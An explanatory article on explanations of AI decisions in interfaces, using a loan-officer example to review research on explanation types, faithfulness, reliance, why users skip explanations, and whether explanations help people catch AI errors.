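# Explanations of AI decisions in user interfaces: when to give them and how users can skip them

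## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and what is it for?

An explanation of an AI decision is information a person receives about why an AI system produced a particular output. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops such explanations because a modern model can contain millions of interconnected variables, and conveying their state to a layperson is extremely difficult (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*). Interfaces therefore show a simplification, such as a chart of the factors that counted or a sentence about what would have changed the result. Which simplification suits people depends on who they are and what they want to do with it.

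### The loan example

A 32-year-old woman with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account applies to a bank for a loan. An AI system scores her application 40 out of 100, which is its estimate of the chance that she will repay. The bank's cut-off is 50, so the system labels the application "high risk". A loan officer sees the label, reads the file and refuses the loan. The applicant's details come from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), where the system refuses her without a loan officer. The scores here are illustrative.

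The officer is the decision-maker. She sees the AI's output, has the file and can overrule the label. The applicant is the affected person. She has the most at stake but never sees the screen, so she can learn the reasons only from the bank's letter or the officer. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a loan officer who wants to check whether the system's recommendation is justified, a refused applicant who wants to know what he could change, and a bank executive who wants to know how the model behaves overall. The executive needs a "global" explanation of the whole model, while the officer and the applicant need a "local" explanation of a single output.

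Someone choosing a film with a recommender is in a simpler position. They see the output, make the decision and live with the result themselves, and a bad choice wastes an evening. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek et al., 2018) cites a list of seven purposes for explanations in recommender systems, including persuasiveness. A film service may reasonably want to persuade a viewer to try something, but an explanation that persuades the loan officer whether or not the label is right would be defective.

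### Four ways to explain the same label

A feature-importance explanation shows how much each input raised or lowered the output. SHAP, a widely used method, assigns one number to each input. Suppose the average applicant scores 65. The officer's screen might then show −22 points for the account balance, −6 for income and +3 for age, which takes the score from 65 to 40. She can quickly see that the balance lowered the score the most.

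A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. For this applicant, the label would have been "low risk" if the balance had been $14,000 and everything else had been the same. In the general form that Wachter and colleagues give, the system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. If those values had been *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, and all other variables had stayed the same, it would have returned *p*′. Ideally the change is as small as possible. But many counterfactuals can be true of one case, and the smallest change may involve something the person cannot alter, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that giving several varied counterfactuals will often be more useful.

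The counterfactual looks like advice, but Günther and colleagues show how much an applicant has to assume to follow it. She might plan to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. If *f* is the scoring function and *t* the cut-off, her plan relies on monotonicity, meaning that *f* stays at or above *t* as her balance rises past $14,000. It also relies on stability, meaning that *f* stays at or above *t* across some range of values around the counterfactual, including her being two years older. Complex models can violate both conditions. She could therefore save for two years and be refused again, even though the counterfactual was correct for the exact values it described.

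The officer could instead look at similar past cases. The demonstration for the toolkit in *AI Explainability 360* (2021) lists earlier customers who resemble the applicant, highlights the values they share with him and gives their repayment outcomes. This suits people who already reason from experience. Others object to it in principle. When Binns and colleagues tried case-based explanations on members of the public, one participant said that one person's bad outcome did not mean a similar person would have one too.

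The last form is a written rationale, a few sentences of ordinary prose such as "The applicant has little in reserve, so one missed pay cheque could interrupt repayments." Arya and colleagues describe a method that learns from explanations by past loan officers and returns new ones in the same terms. Large language models can now write a rationale for almost any output.

These forms give different information, and people tend not to notice. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about an applicant's score for a higher credit-card limit. All nine could tell from a feature-importance chart which factors had counted most. Four also took the chart as evidence of how the score would move if a factor changed, which it does not show. With the counterfactual, all nine understood what the applicant could change, but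 seven assumed that the factors in it had mattered most to the original score. The counterfactual does not show that, because income might have lowered the score heavily even if a modest change in savings is the smallest change that would qualify the applicant for the higher limit.

### What a confidence figure adds

Many interfaces show how sure the system is. In the loan case, the score already shows this. A 40 percent chance of repayment means a 60 percent chance of default, so the "high risk" label is fairly uncertain. A score of 3 would carry the same label with far less doubt. Knowing the difference helps an officer decide where to spend her time. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied a simple rule to the answers from one of their experiments, on visual puzzles, after it had ended. The rule took the AI's answer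 when its top probability was well above the second highest, and otherwise kept the person's. Accuracy would have been 69.5 percent, against the 60.5 percent that participants reached when they saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. Because the rule was only applied afterwards to the same answers, the result shows potential more than a tested design.

A confidence figure is not an explanation. An officer who sees only "60 percent" learns nothing about balances or incomes, and has no way to see that the system used an out-of-date bank statement. The figure can also be high when the answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues found that the language model they tested often gave very high probabilities to incorrect answers on logic questions from a law-school admission test.

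### Faithfulness

Suppose the written rationale cites low savings, but the model's decision depended mainly on the applicant's postcode. The officer would find the text sensible and would be misinformed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Written rationales are especially likely to be plausible without being faithful, because a text generator trained on human explanations learns to produce what a person would have written, whether or not the model worked that way. The same paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

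Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether the explanation helps observers predict what the model will do with related inputs. In the loan example, one group would see the label with its explanation and another would see the label alone. Both would then predict what the system would do if the same applicant had $9,000 in the account. If the explanation is faithful, the first group should predict better. Other tests can give different results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces the differences to three choices: which altered inputs to compare, how to judge the model's response to them, and how to combine the results. Two reasonable criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so a vendor's claim that its explanations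 are "faithful" means little unless one knows which test was used.

### Purposes that conflict

The officer's first use for an explanation is to catch errors. If the chart shows that a $4,000 balance was the decisive factor against the application, and the file lists a second account with $20,000 in it, she has grounds to overrule the label. She may also want to learn to judge later applications better by herself. Wachter and colleagues set out three aims for affected people: understanding why the decision was made, having grounds to contest it, and knowing what to change to get a better result next time. Some laws support some of these aims. The applicant, the officer and the bank may also want the reassurance of feeling that somebody had reasons for the decision.

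One explanation rarely serves them all. The $14,000 counterfactual gives the applicant something to act on, but it is little help with a complaint because it leaves out most of the facts the bank considered and doesn't show whether they were right. Statistics about people like her can help with a complaint but don't give her anything to act on. A participant in the study by Binns and colleagues dismissed a figure on how many women had had their accounts frozen, because there was nothing one could do with it, but someone who suspected discrimination would want that figure.

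The bank also has an interest in limiting what it explains. Precise advice on how to pass may help applicants who only want to look creditworthy, a worry that another of those participants raised unprompted. Wachter and colleagues list such gaming among the reasons why organisations withhold details, along with trade secrets and the privacy of others. Similar past cases help the officer, for example, but they contain other people's financial histories, which the bank could hardly print in the applicant's letter.

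The most important conflict for interface design is between reassuring users and helping them catch errors. Explanations can raise people's confidence without making their decisions more accurate, and an officer who becomes more confident in a wrong label is worse off than one who had no explanation.

### Trust and reliance

Whether an explanation has worked depends on whether one measures trust or reliance. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the AI's advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points to motives such as saving time and reducing workload. For example, an officer with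 thirty files left at four o'clock may accept labels she doubts, while a colleague who thinks highly of the system may still check every label.

A high trust score is weak evidence that an explanation helps. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI when they should. To find that out, one has to look separately at how people respond to right and wrong outputs. Reliance is calibrated when people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

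For example, a loan officer might review ten applications with an AI that labels six of them correctly. If she accepts five of those six labels, her agreement rate, the share of correct outputs that she accepts, is 5/6, or 83 percent. If she corrects one of the four wrong labels, her recovery rate, the share of wrong outputs that she replaces with the right answer, is 1/4, or 25 percent. Both measures come from Cohen and colleagues, who also set their AI's accuracy at six in ten. Participants in their study, who solved visual puzzles, corrected between 16 and 38 percent of the AI's errors, depending on what they saw alongside its answer. Agreement was far higher than recovery throughout.

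Overall accuracy follows from the two rates:

accuracy = (share of outputs that are right × agreement) + (share that are wrong × recovery)

For this officer, that is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 60 percent, the same as the AI's score without her. Comparing her with three imaginary colleagues shows how little we can learn from the acceptance rate.

| Officer | Labels accepted, of 10 | Agreement | Recovery | Correct decisions, of 10 |
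|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer above | 8 | 83% | 25% | 6 |
| A discerning colleague | 8 | 100% | 50% | 8 |
| An unlucky colleague | 8 | 67% | 0% | 4 |
| One who accepts everything | 10 | 100% | 0% | 6 |

Three of the four officers accept eight labels in ten, but they make between four and eight correct decisions, so acceptance rates don't show how well they decide. Accuracy alone is not enough either, because the first officer, who reads the files, gets the same number right as the last, who does not. If the system were right 19 times in 20, the officer who accepts everything would look excellent until the system made a mistake.

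*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in an experiment with 240 people. The participants got price advice for used cars from an AI that combined an assessment of a car's photos with one of its specifications. Some participants also saw the two separate assessments. When these matched, people followed the combined advice more often, which a product team that tracked acceptance would have counted as a success. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments matched.

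Even the agreement rate somewhat overstates the AI's influence, because the officer may have reached the same verdict on her own. Raees and Papangelis therefore favour recording her verdict before she sees the AI's label. Researchers can then count how often she switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often she keeps a right answer when the AI is wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments in their review used this kind of sequence. Unlike laboratories, banks cannot count all the errors, because they never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

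### The designer's four choices

The designer of the officer's screen must first decide whether it should explain the label at all, and if so, when. The explanation can appear with every label, only on request (an on-demand explanation), or only in chosen cases, such as scores close to the cut-off. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) reviews 58 studies of end users and describes a combined approach in which an explanation appears automatically and people can ask for more.

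Designers also choose how much detail to show. The screen could show a single line, "account balance too low", and let the officer open the full chart and the past cases in layers beneath it, which is called progressive disclosure. The remaining choice is how easily she can skip the explanation. She might be free to ignore a panel at the side of the screen, or she might have to enter her own verdict before the label appears. Requiring her verdict first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. It takes her extra time on every file, including those where the AI was right.

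## How often do people want an explanation, and how often do they skip it?

People want explanations of AI outputs less often than their survey answers suggest, and they often spend only a few seconds on one they didn't ask for. They skip explanations mainly because they expect to learn nothing, find reading them too much effort, or would rather not know what they contain. A loan officer who ignores the chart for an applicant she already considered risky may be using her time well, but if she ignores it because it might show that the score depends on gender, she puts her own interests ahead of the applicant's. The bank can't tell from its usage records which reason she had.

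### What people say and what they do

People seldom want explanations in everyday software. In *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) studied low-stakes systems that adapt to each user. They first interviewed 21 people, who could often make sense of a system without an explanation and tended to think that viewing one wouldn't be worth the effort. They then asked 14 people to keep a diary for two weeks. The diarists wanted an explanation in only 7 percent of their entries.

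People express more interest in explanations when a researcher asks what they would like. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) covers loan applications and targeted advertisements, and its respondents were willing to accept some complexity. They didn't much like counterfactuals unless the system had refused them. That makes sense, because someone who got the loan doesn't need to know what would have changed the result.

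Such answers probably overstate demand. When a researcher offers a particular explanation, people tend to accept it because they see no downside. In *Identifying Explanation Needs*, Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) call this the "why-not mentality", a term they take from Droste and colleagues. Open questions have a different flaw, because people have to imagine needs they may never have had. In earlier work, Deters and others avoided both problems by making explanations available at every point in a program and tracking which ones people requested. This method requires someone to write an explanation for every part of the program in advance.

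The diary study falls between a survey and a usage log, because the diarists reported their own wishes but did so during ordinary use, when reading an explanation would have taken real time. Their 7 percent comes from software whose mistakes did little harm, so it would be a poor estimate for a loan officer or a doctor. For them, it is more useful to know what makes people want explanations more often.

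### What makes people want an explanation

Disagreement with the AI is one of the clearest reasons people want an explanation. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) interviewed 32 people without technical training about four AI systems, which estimated house prices, predicted diabetes, drove a car and identified birds. Participants picked and ranked the information they would need in various situations, using cards that showed twelve kinds, such as a feature-importance chart or a similar case. When the AI's prediction matched their expectations, some didn't want to look further. One would "not even waste my time" on it. When the prediction contradicted their expectations, most wanted to know why. They asked for a list of the main factors so that they could compare the AI's reasons with their own, and some wanted to check whether it had all the information they had.

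However, some participants who were confident in their own judgement would have trusted the AI less and left its explanation unread. Others would have asked a human expert for a second opinion. Disagreement therefore seems to raise demand for explanations mainly among people who think the AI might be right. An officer with twenty years' experience and a low opinion of the scoring system, for example, may skip the explanation because she disagrees with the label.

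A few participants wanted reasons even when they agreed with the AI. One, imagining herself selling a house, wanted a list of points to use if a buyer complained about the price. Others wanted to improve a result they already accepted, for example by lowering their risk of diabetes. An interface that explains only surprising outputs would not help these people.

People also differ in what they ask. Jin and colleagues trace a widely used list of question types to Lim and Dey (2009), who collected online participants' questions about context-aware systems, meaning software that responds to its user's situation. The list includes why the system did something, why it did not do something else, what would happen if an input changed, how to get a different result, how certain the system is and what information it used. An officer who suspects that a bank statement is out of date wants to know what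 information the system used. The balance and its date would answer her question, so she could ignore a chart of seven factors.

Surprise can make people want an explanation even when they have no opinion about what the output should be, and even when the surprise is pleasant. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a fictitious dating site and recruited 227 single people in the United States. They told participants that the site normally found five "Top Picks" for each user, then showed each one two, five or ten, with a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a concise one or none. The detailed explanation increased trust and people's sense that they understood the system when they got two or ten matches. The concise one worked better when they got five.

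Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the university's account of the same experiment, differs on the details. In it, a simple explanation was enough for people who got ten matches, and those who got five needed none. In both accounts, people who got fewer matches than promised benefited from a detailed explanation. The researchers had expected people with ten matches to take their good luck at face value, but these participants were curious too. Joseph Walther, one of the researchers, suggested that people question a machine more freely than they would a person, because asking someone to justify their behaviour is intrusive and can be awkward. The experiment measured people's trust and their sense of understanding, though, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone judge the matches.

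People are also more interested in explanations when the stakes are high. For *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people without a technical background when they would want to know why a search engine had returned particular results. They mostly wanted explanations for complex or important searches, such as medical ones, and for products and places they would deal with in person. They also questioned results that seemed irrelevant or came from unfamiliar sources. Some struggled to understand what an explanation of search results would be. Participants found Google's existing explanations too obvious, and people who learn nothing new from one explanation have little reason to open the next.

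People do not always want an explanation, even when the stakes are high. One participant in Jin and colleagues' interviews thought that he could not judge an AI's medical reasoning even if he saw it, and that knowing how accurate the AI was would be enough to reassure him.

### Signs that someone needs an explanation

If surprise and confusion make people want explanations, software might detect those reactions and offer an explanation at the right moment. Deters and colleagues asked 66 people when they had needed something explained in the three programs they had used most recently, and what they had done and felt at the time. From the answers they compiled 17 user behaviours, 8 software events, and 14 emotions and physical reactions that could signal a need for explanation.

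The behaviour people mentioned most often, 44 times, was moving back and forth through the program. Many had abandoned what they were doing or repeated the same action. People also mentioned errors, but not every error called for an immediate explanation. Someone who mistypes a password once probably knows what went wrong, but needs help after several wrong attempts. Events in the software included unusual responses, such as a navigation system suggesting a different route from the normal one. People reported a negative emotion, most often annoyance, in more than 60 percent of the cases where they had needed an explanation.

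Of the 163 needs in this catalogue, 99 were about how to do something in the software and only 35 were about why it had behaved as it did. These 35 are the closest to questions about an AI's output. For nearly nine in ten of them, people described behaviour that the software could in principle have detected, such as restarting it or repeating an action to see what would happen. But the participants were recalling their own behaviour, and nobody has yet shown how reliably a running system could use such signs to tell when someone needs an explanation.

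These signs have another limit in decision support, because they all come from people who noticed that they were confused. An officer who accepts a wrong "high risk" label in three seconds doesn't scroll up and down, restart the program or sigh. She doesn't sense that anything needs explaining, so a system that waited for signs of confusion would not help her catch the error.

### How long people look at an explanation

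The best evidence on this kind of quick acceptance comes from *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to compare ways of presenting explanations and assumed that participants would read them. They found that many had not, so they examined when people pay attention to explanations.

Each participant judged 15 real cases of university students in Portugal and predicted whether the student would finish the degree or drop out, supposedly so that extra support could go to those who needed it. Participants saw a table with the student's grades, credits, family background, tuition and debts, and made a first choice. They then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Depending on the participant's group, the suggestion came with no explanation, colour highlighting on the table, a bar chart or a written text. The three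 types of explanation all showed feature importance. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and participants did not learn after each case whether they had been right. The analysis covers 283 people.

In 44.8 percent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the second step, which included reading the AI's suggestion and the explanation and making the final choice. The researchers also tested attention by hiding an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer, which went against the AI's suggestion. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire, 87 percent did not follow the instruction.

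That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case of the set. Everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer, and the AI had just agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well. Some participants may also have read it and ignored it because it asked them to give an answer they knew was false. The test shows that few people read closely when they have no reason to doubt the answer, but it cannot show how many would have missed a warning in a difficult case.

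The timings support this reading. People took 54 percent as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. Compared with the group that had no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4 times as long with the text. Some of that difference is the time it takes to read a paragraph. But agreement shortened the final step by a similar proportion in every group, including the one with no explanation, so at least part of the time saved must have been time people would otherwise have spent reconsidering their answer.

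Those who hurried were no less accurate:

| Time taken over the final choice | Final choices that were correct |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

These results don't show that explanations are useless or that reading them makes people worse, because people chose how long to spend and probably spent longest on the cases they found hardest. Participants tended to decide quickly when they agreed with the AI, and an answer is more likely to be right when two fairly good judges reach it separately. Copying the AI every time would also have been quick, and would have scored 73 percent. Participants as a whole scored 72.3 percent, up from 65.5 percent before they saw the AI's suggestions. A fast and accurate participant may have taken in the highlighting at a glance, or may not have looked at it at all.

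When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 42.9 percent of the time. They switched in 48 percent of cases where the AI was right and 34 percent where it was wrong, so they had only some ability to tell the difference. The text and the bar chart, which people spent longest on, also made switching much more likely. With the text, the odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high as with no explanation. But among participants without previous experience of AI, the text led 76.7 percent to switch when the AI was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong. They spent more time on the explanation, and it persuaded them almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Participants with experience of AI were better at telling the difference with the text, at 51.1 and 36.9 percent. Spillner and colleagues did not test these last comparisons statistically, so they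 are suggestive at most.

The study also has limits as evidence about skipping. The participants were online workers with no responsibility for any student, and a university adviser might read more carefully. Everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more attached to it, and the longer they had spent on that first choice, the less often they changed it. Most importantly, the researchers inferred attention from how long people took. They suggest that later studies could track eye movements or let people choose whether to see an explanation.

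### Choosing not to know

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) gave people that choice. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real loans of $10,000. Each considered two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one as low risk and the other as high risk. According to Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants could approve both loans or only one.

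*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's prediction when they had the option, but only about 45 percent chose to see the explanation. The registered plan called for a quarter of participants to choose whether to see the prediction and three quarters to choose only whether to see the explanation, so the two percentages probably come from partly different groups. Still, the gap is wide. Participants were much more interested in the AI's conclusion than in how it was reached, a distinction that discussions of transparency often blur.

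Chan also varied what participants stood to gain. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the loan was repaid, which gave them the same interest as the lender. Those with the repayment bonus were more likely to ask for the prediction, which could help them earn the dollar, but they were also more likely to decline the explanation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, gives the difference in declining as 8.8 percentage points. The difference was largest when participants had learned that the explanation could involve race and gender.

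Chan attributes loan officers' refusal of free explanations for predictions they were relying on, even with money at stake, to wilful ignorance. An explanation might reveal that the AI had marked a borrower down for being female or non-white. The officer would then have to choose between following a discriminatory recommendation and risking her bonus. Without the explanation, she can follow the same recommendation and tell herself that she knew of nothing wrong with it.

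To test this, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender in one version with an arbitrary detail, which the registered plan specified as whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. The explanation would have taken about as much effort to read, but it could no longer reveal discrimination. The difference between the two bonus groups almost vanished. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. This suggests that the repayment bonus didn't merely make people impatient, since impatient people should have skipped these explanations too.

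The participants had reason to expect that an explanation might make the decision harder. When people saw that race and gender had contributed to one borrower's higher risk estimate, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally instead of favouring the one the AI rated less risky. This difference remained after Chan accounted for how accurate they thought the AI was, so they seem to have objected to how the AI reached its prediction.

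In another part of the experiment, participants could reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation. They imposed penalties 51 percent higher on people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced it. A loan officer who leaves the panel closed may feel less responsible for the result, but a customer or colleague may judge her more harshly for not looking.

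Wilful ignorance accounts for only part of the skipping. More than half of the participants declined the explanation, and the repayment bonus raised that share by around nine percentage points. Many people with a fixed bonus, who had nothing to lose by knowing, also declined it. Some may have thought the prediction was enough, or may have wanted to finish the task. The experiment was not designed to separate those motives.

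### Undervaluing a useful explanation

The second experiment in Chan's *Value of AI Explanations* (2025) tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them. Participants earned more if they correctly guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and the AI had labelled them "high risk". Participants could bid for an explanation that named the main factor behind the label. Chan planned to use a standard bidding procedure in which participants state the most they would pay, and buy the explanation only if a randomly drawn price is no higher than that. Because the bid does not set the price, participants gain nothing by understating what the explanation is worth to them.

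After the first bid, participants received a private note about the borrower's two-year employment gap. Such gaps usually mean that someone lost a job, and that was the pattern in the data the AI had learned from. But this borrower had spent the two years in full-time professional training.

The note made the explanation more valuable because a participant with only the note could not tell whether it undermined the label. If the explanation showed that the employment gap was the main factor, the participant would know that the label was based on a misunderstanding and could discount it. If the main factor was something else, such as existing debts, the note would be largely irrelevant and the label would still apply.

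Bids should therefore have gone up, but they fell by 25.6 percent. People probably took the note as a replacement for the explanation, because they had just learned something about the borrower and felt less need to learn more. When Chan gave participants a short tutorial on the two possibilities, bids rose by 23.7 percent. That makes it unlikely that people bid less the second time merely because they were tired of the task.

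Loan officers are often in this position because they know things that the system does not. Once the officer has found the applicant's second account, with $20,000 in it, she may feel that she understands the case and doesn't need the chart. But only the chart shows whether the low balance in the first account produced the label.

### Telling the reasons apart

A log of unopened panels does not show why people left them closed, but the pattern of skipping gives some clues. Officers who expect to learn nothing will skip mostly when the label matches their own view. This usually does little harm, but if they and the AI have made the same mistake, they have no reason to open the panel and check. The bids for explanations show that people can also be wrong about having nothing to learn. In that experiment, a short tutorial corrected them. Making the explanation easier to read would not have done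 so, because it was only one line long.

If people skip explanations because reading them takes effort, a shorter explanation should bring them back. The times that Spillner and colleagues recorded give a rough idea of that effort, since people spent about twice as long on a written text as on highlighting. A shorter format would not bring back someone who prefers not to know, and a chart that makes the influence of gender obvious at a glance would give that person more reason to keep the panel closed.

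Paying people for good results can also have opposite effects. If people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, higher pay for correct answers should make them check more. In line with this, Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that paying participants 50 cents rather than 1 cent for each maze they solved correctly with an AI's help reduced overreliance. In Chan's experiment, however, a bonus for repaid loans made people less willing to see the explanation. Unlike a maze, a loan can raise a question of fairness. A bank that pays its officers according to how many loans are repaid may therefore make them more attentive to the risk score but less willing to find out whether it discriminates.

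## When does an explanation help people catch an AI's mistakes?

An explanation helps people catch an AI's mistakes when it gives them something they can check against the case in front of them, and checking takes much less effort than working out the answer alone. Most explanations that researchers have tested don't do this. Many make people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong, so a loan officer who reads every explanation carefully may still accept wrong answers.

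### Explanations and wrong answers

In experiments on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and spotting fake hotel reviews, people did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI would have done better still by itself. In one of the hotel-review experiments, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, people with the AI 74.6 percent, and the AI alone 87.0 percent. Anyone who copied the AI more often would have improved, so the gain that for years made explanations seem to work doesn't show that they helped people spot errors.

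Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people are. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had around 100 in each group. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with book reviews, and others answered 20 logic questions like those in American law school admission tests. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. On the reviews, participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90 percent, which they could not reach by copying the AI's answers.

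The comparison group saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer and, in some groups, the words that counted against it. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent, people with the AI's answer and confidence figure scored 89 percent, and people who also saw the words in favour of the answer scored 88 percent. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not improve scores further.

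On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages hid these opposite effects. When a researcher picked the highlighted phrases by hand, 53 percent of participants judging beer reviews found the explanations useful, compared with 38 percent when the machine picked them, but the hand-picked phrases did not improve decisions.

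Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5 percent. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people judged correctly without help, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious errors and began to discount its advice. In a sample of participants' comments, 30 percent of those judging book reviews described mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11 percent of those answering logic questions. If that is why accuracy improved, the explanations contributed little, because participants could already see the right answer.

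Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also show no clear average benefit from explanations. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others, people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a summary of that analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference across more than 300 measured effects. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations may still help on some tasks and do harm on others, with the effects cancelling out in the average.

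Explanations have not helped professionals either. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts at the company Feedzai used a model's risk score to review real past online purchases whose outcomes were known. Their decisions were no better with explanations from three popular methods, including SHAP, than with the score alone. The analysts did this kind of work every day, so inexperience can't explain the result.

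Written reasons may be especially persuasive when the AI recommends a refusal. In one experiment, evaluators judged real entries to a social-impact competition alone, with a language model's recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the rationale made evaluators follow the model more, particularly when it recommended rejecting an entry. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* appears to describe the same experiment, and reports that recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the verdicts of four experts, but adding rationales brought no further gain. Both are second-hand reports, so they deserve less weight than the other experiments here. The finding would still matter to a bank, because a "high risk" label is in effect a recommendation to refuse.

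Part of the reason may be that people mistake a feeling of understanding for actual understanding. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need? (2025)*, participants who trusted the system more, or found its explanations more useful, took more of its correct advice but also gave up more of their own correct answers. Participants who scored higher on a test of how the system used its inputs made better decisions overall. These are correlations, and more capable participants may have done better on both the test and the decisions.

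### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos et al. argue that people accept an AI's wrong answers because checking them often isn't worth the effort. Accepting an answer takes no effort, unlike doing the task alone or checking the AI's work. An explanation changes people's choice only if it makes checking much easier, and many explanations in earlier experiments did not. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the calories in each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much work as estimating the total from scratch.

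An experiment with mazes tested this account. Participants had to pick the true exit from four options, and a simulated AI suggested an exit, which was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation was the AI's route, drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line instead of searching the whole maze.

| Study | Participants | What differed | Result |
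|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of maze; route or no route | The route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 × 50 squares), with no clear effect in small (10 × 10) or medium ones (25 × 25) |
| 2 | 340, half of them from Study 1 | Route drawn on the maze or written out in words | Overreliance was lower with the drawn route, in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from Studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the explanation made the error | The more obvious the error, the lower the overreliance |
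| 4 | 114 | Pay of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze; route or no route | Higher pay and the drawn route each reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | Size of maze, or drawn against written route | People gave up more pay for a route in harder mazes, and for a drawn one |

Some studies reused participants, so the total is 731 people. The result for the large mazes is the most important because it shows that an explanation can reduce overreliance without anything that forces people to think. Accuracy also rose in the large mazes. The theory predicted an improvement in the medium mazes as well, but the estimate, though in the predicted direction, was too uncertain to support this.

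The written route ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the drawn one, but people had to trace it on the maze word by word. It did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. Checking was much easier for one group in Study 3, whose line turned blue once it had crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong exit. The group had only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate is probably not zero, but it must be low.

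Study 5 measured how many credits participants would give up for an explanation. They could solve a maze with the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits, or with the suggestion and the route for fewer. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice until it approached the point where the participant had no preference between the two options. Participants would give up about 17 more credits for the route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one. They seem to have had a fair idea of when an explanation would save them work.

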